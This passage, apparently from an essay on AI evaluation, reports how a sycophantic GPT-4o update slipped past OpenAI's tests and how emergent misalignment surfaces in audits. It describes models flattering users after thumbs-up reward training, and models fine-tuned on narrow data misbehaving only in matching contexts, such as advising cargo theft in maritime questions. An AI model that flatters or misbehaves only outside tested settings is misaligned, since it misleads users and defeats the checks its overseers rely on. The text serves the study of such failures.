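OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop a sycophantic update in April 2025, even though the company knew what sycophancy was and did not want it. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions informally called "vibe checks", and some of them reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off".

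OpenAI considered withholding the update based on these impressions alone, but released it because of the positive signals from users. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company expected. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

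The testers noticed the oddity, and the people in charge of the release knew about it. But by OpenAI's account, the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. They had recognised that something was wrong without knowing what it was, as some of Bruner and Postman's students did with the trick cards. The company debated the testers' impressions but gave more weight to the measurements.

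The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the main mistake was that OpenAI had let its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong call and should have paid closer attention. But the criticism is easy to make afterwards. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and it did not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that caused no trouble. If they usually felt that way, their unease about this version was weak evidence of a problem.

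A better reason to distrust the measurements was that they were less independent of the training than the testers' impressions were. One change in the update rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and the A/B tests then used thumbs-up ratings, among other things, to judge the result. If people tend to approve of flattery, this training encourages the model to flatter, which then improves its test results.

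None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although the company's specification prohibited it and the company had research on related problems. The specification defined the fault, but OpenAI still needed a test to detect it. OpenAI has since said it will add such a test and will block a release on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results look good.

### Audits without a particular hypothesis

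A test for sycophancy will not detect a model's tendency to mention goblins. Developers therefore also run open-ended audits, in which a person or another model holds many different conversations with the model under study, often long ones, and flags whatever looks wrong. Auditors can then look for a pattern in the flagged conversations and design a narrower test for it.

Such audits are most useful when misbehaviour depends on the setting. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on recipes in which fish and seafood dishes included a poisonous ingredient and all others were harmless. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Similarly, some remedies for emergent misalignment make a model look almost fully aligned on the usual questions, but it still misbehaves when a question resembles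 the original training data.

Suppose that one test question in 200 involves the sea and that the model answers 20 per cent of those badly. Only one answer in 1,000 would then be bad, and an auditor who asked 1,000 varied questions would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one. She would also have to realise that the bad answer was connected to the sea. Evans thinks that wide-ranging tests can at least raise suspicions for researchers to follow up, and that methods for detecting misalignment directly inside a network do not yet work well enough to replace these tests.

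Chen and colleagues' work suggests that a broad audit can give uncertain results. They removed suspicious examples from a set of ordinary conversations and fine-tuned models on the rest. On multiple-choice tests for known failures, this usually produced the best-behaved models. They then audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in open-ended conversations. Fine-tuning raised the score for concerning behaviour by 0.13 with the full data and by 0.09 with the filtered data, but the margins of error overlapped. A reduction appeared only in the longest audits, of 30 turns. An audit of this kind also depends on someone's idea of what is concerning, so it could easily miss a harmless oddity that reveals something about training.

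Insiders can miss a problem even in models they use regularly. According to Evans, Anthropic had trained some models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, so that it could measure their capabilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had not intended and the people who worked with them had not noticed.

### Collecting curiosities or making discoveries

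Some researchers think that without an agreed theory, results like these accumulate as isolated curiosities. Li and colleagues complain that most work on emergent misalignment reports new behaviours as coincidental discoveries, made under different conditions, instead of exploring the effect systematically from unified principles. They want researchers to study how the effect depends on training data. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations at low* raises the related worry that behavioural tests rely heavily on chance, and that the original result could have been missed.

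The pseudonymous researcher Janus disagrees in a comment that *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes. Janus argues that it should be normal in this field to notice odd things during research and then investigate them, because language models are so complex that people are bad at thinking of the most interesting questions in advance. *On Emergent Misalignment* itself praises the discovery as science done right.

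The known cases favour Janus's account of how surprises come to light. Betley's team relied on a rule about self-reports, and the researcher who noticed the goblins relied on having read a lot of the model's answers. Evans's team also discovered by accident that a model trained to use obsolete nineteenth-century bird names sometimes answers other questions as if it were living in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. Nobody needed a theory of language models to find that strange. But these, like Kuhn's own cases, are surprises that people noticed, and there is no count of those that people with equally modest expectations overlooked.

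Li and colleagues have the stronger case about what happens after an anomaly is noticed. A theory would help researchers decide whether a misalignment rate of 5 per cent after training on bad taste in films is the same phenomenon as 20 per cent after training on insecure code, or just the disturbance that any fine-tuning causes. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* tries to settle this by classifying the ways the effects of training can spread and reserving that term for one of them, but without a theory the choice of boundary is partly subjective. Even so, researchers have done more than collect examples. They have corrected an artefact of length, shown that format matters and built forecasts that beat chance, mostly by varying the training data and comparing the results.

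Evans ended his 2025 talk by asking whether anyone could predict such behaviour in advance instead of discovering it by accident. To test how far the present regularities extend, Chen and colleagues propose developing a forecaster with some kinds of failure left out, then checking whether it still flags the data that cause them. If it does, researchers can use patterns from past surprises to anticipate problems that nobody has named yet. Otherwise, they will probably need either a theory or more accidental discoveries.
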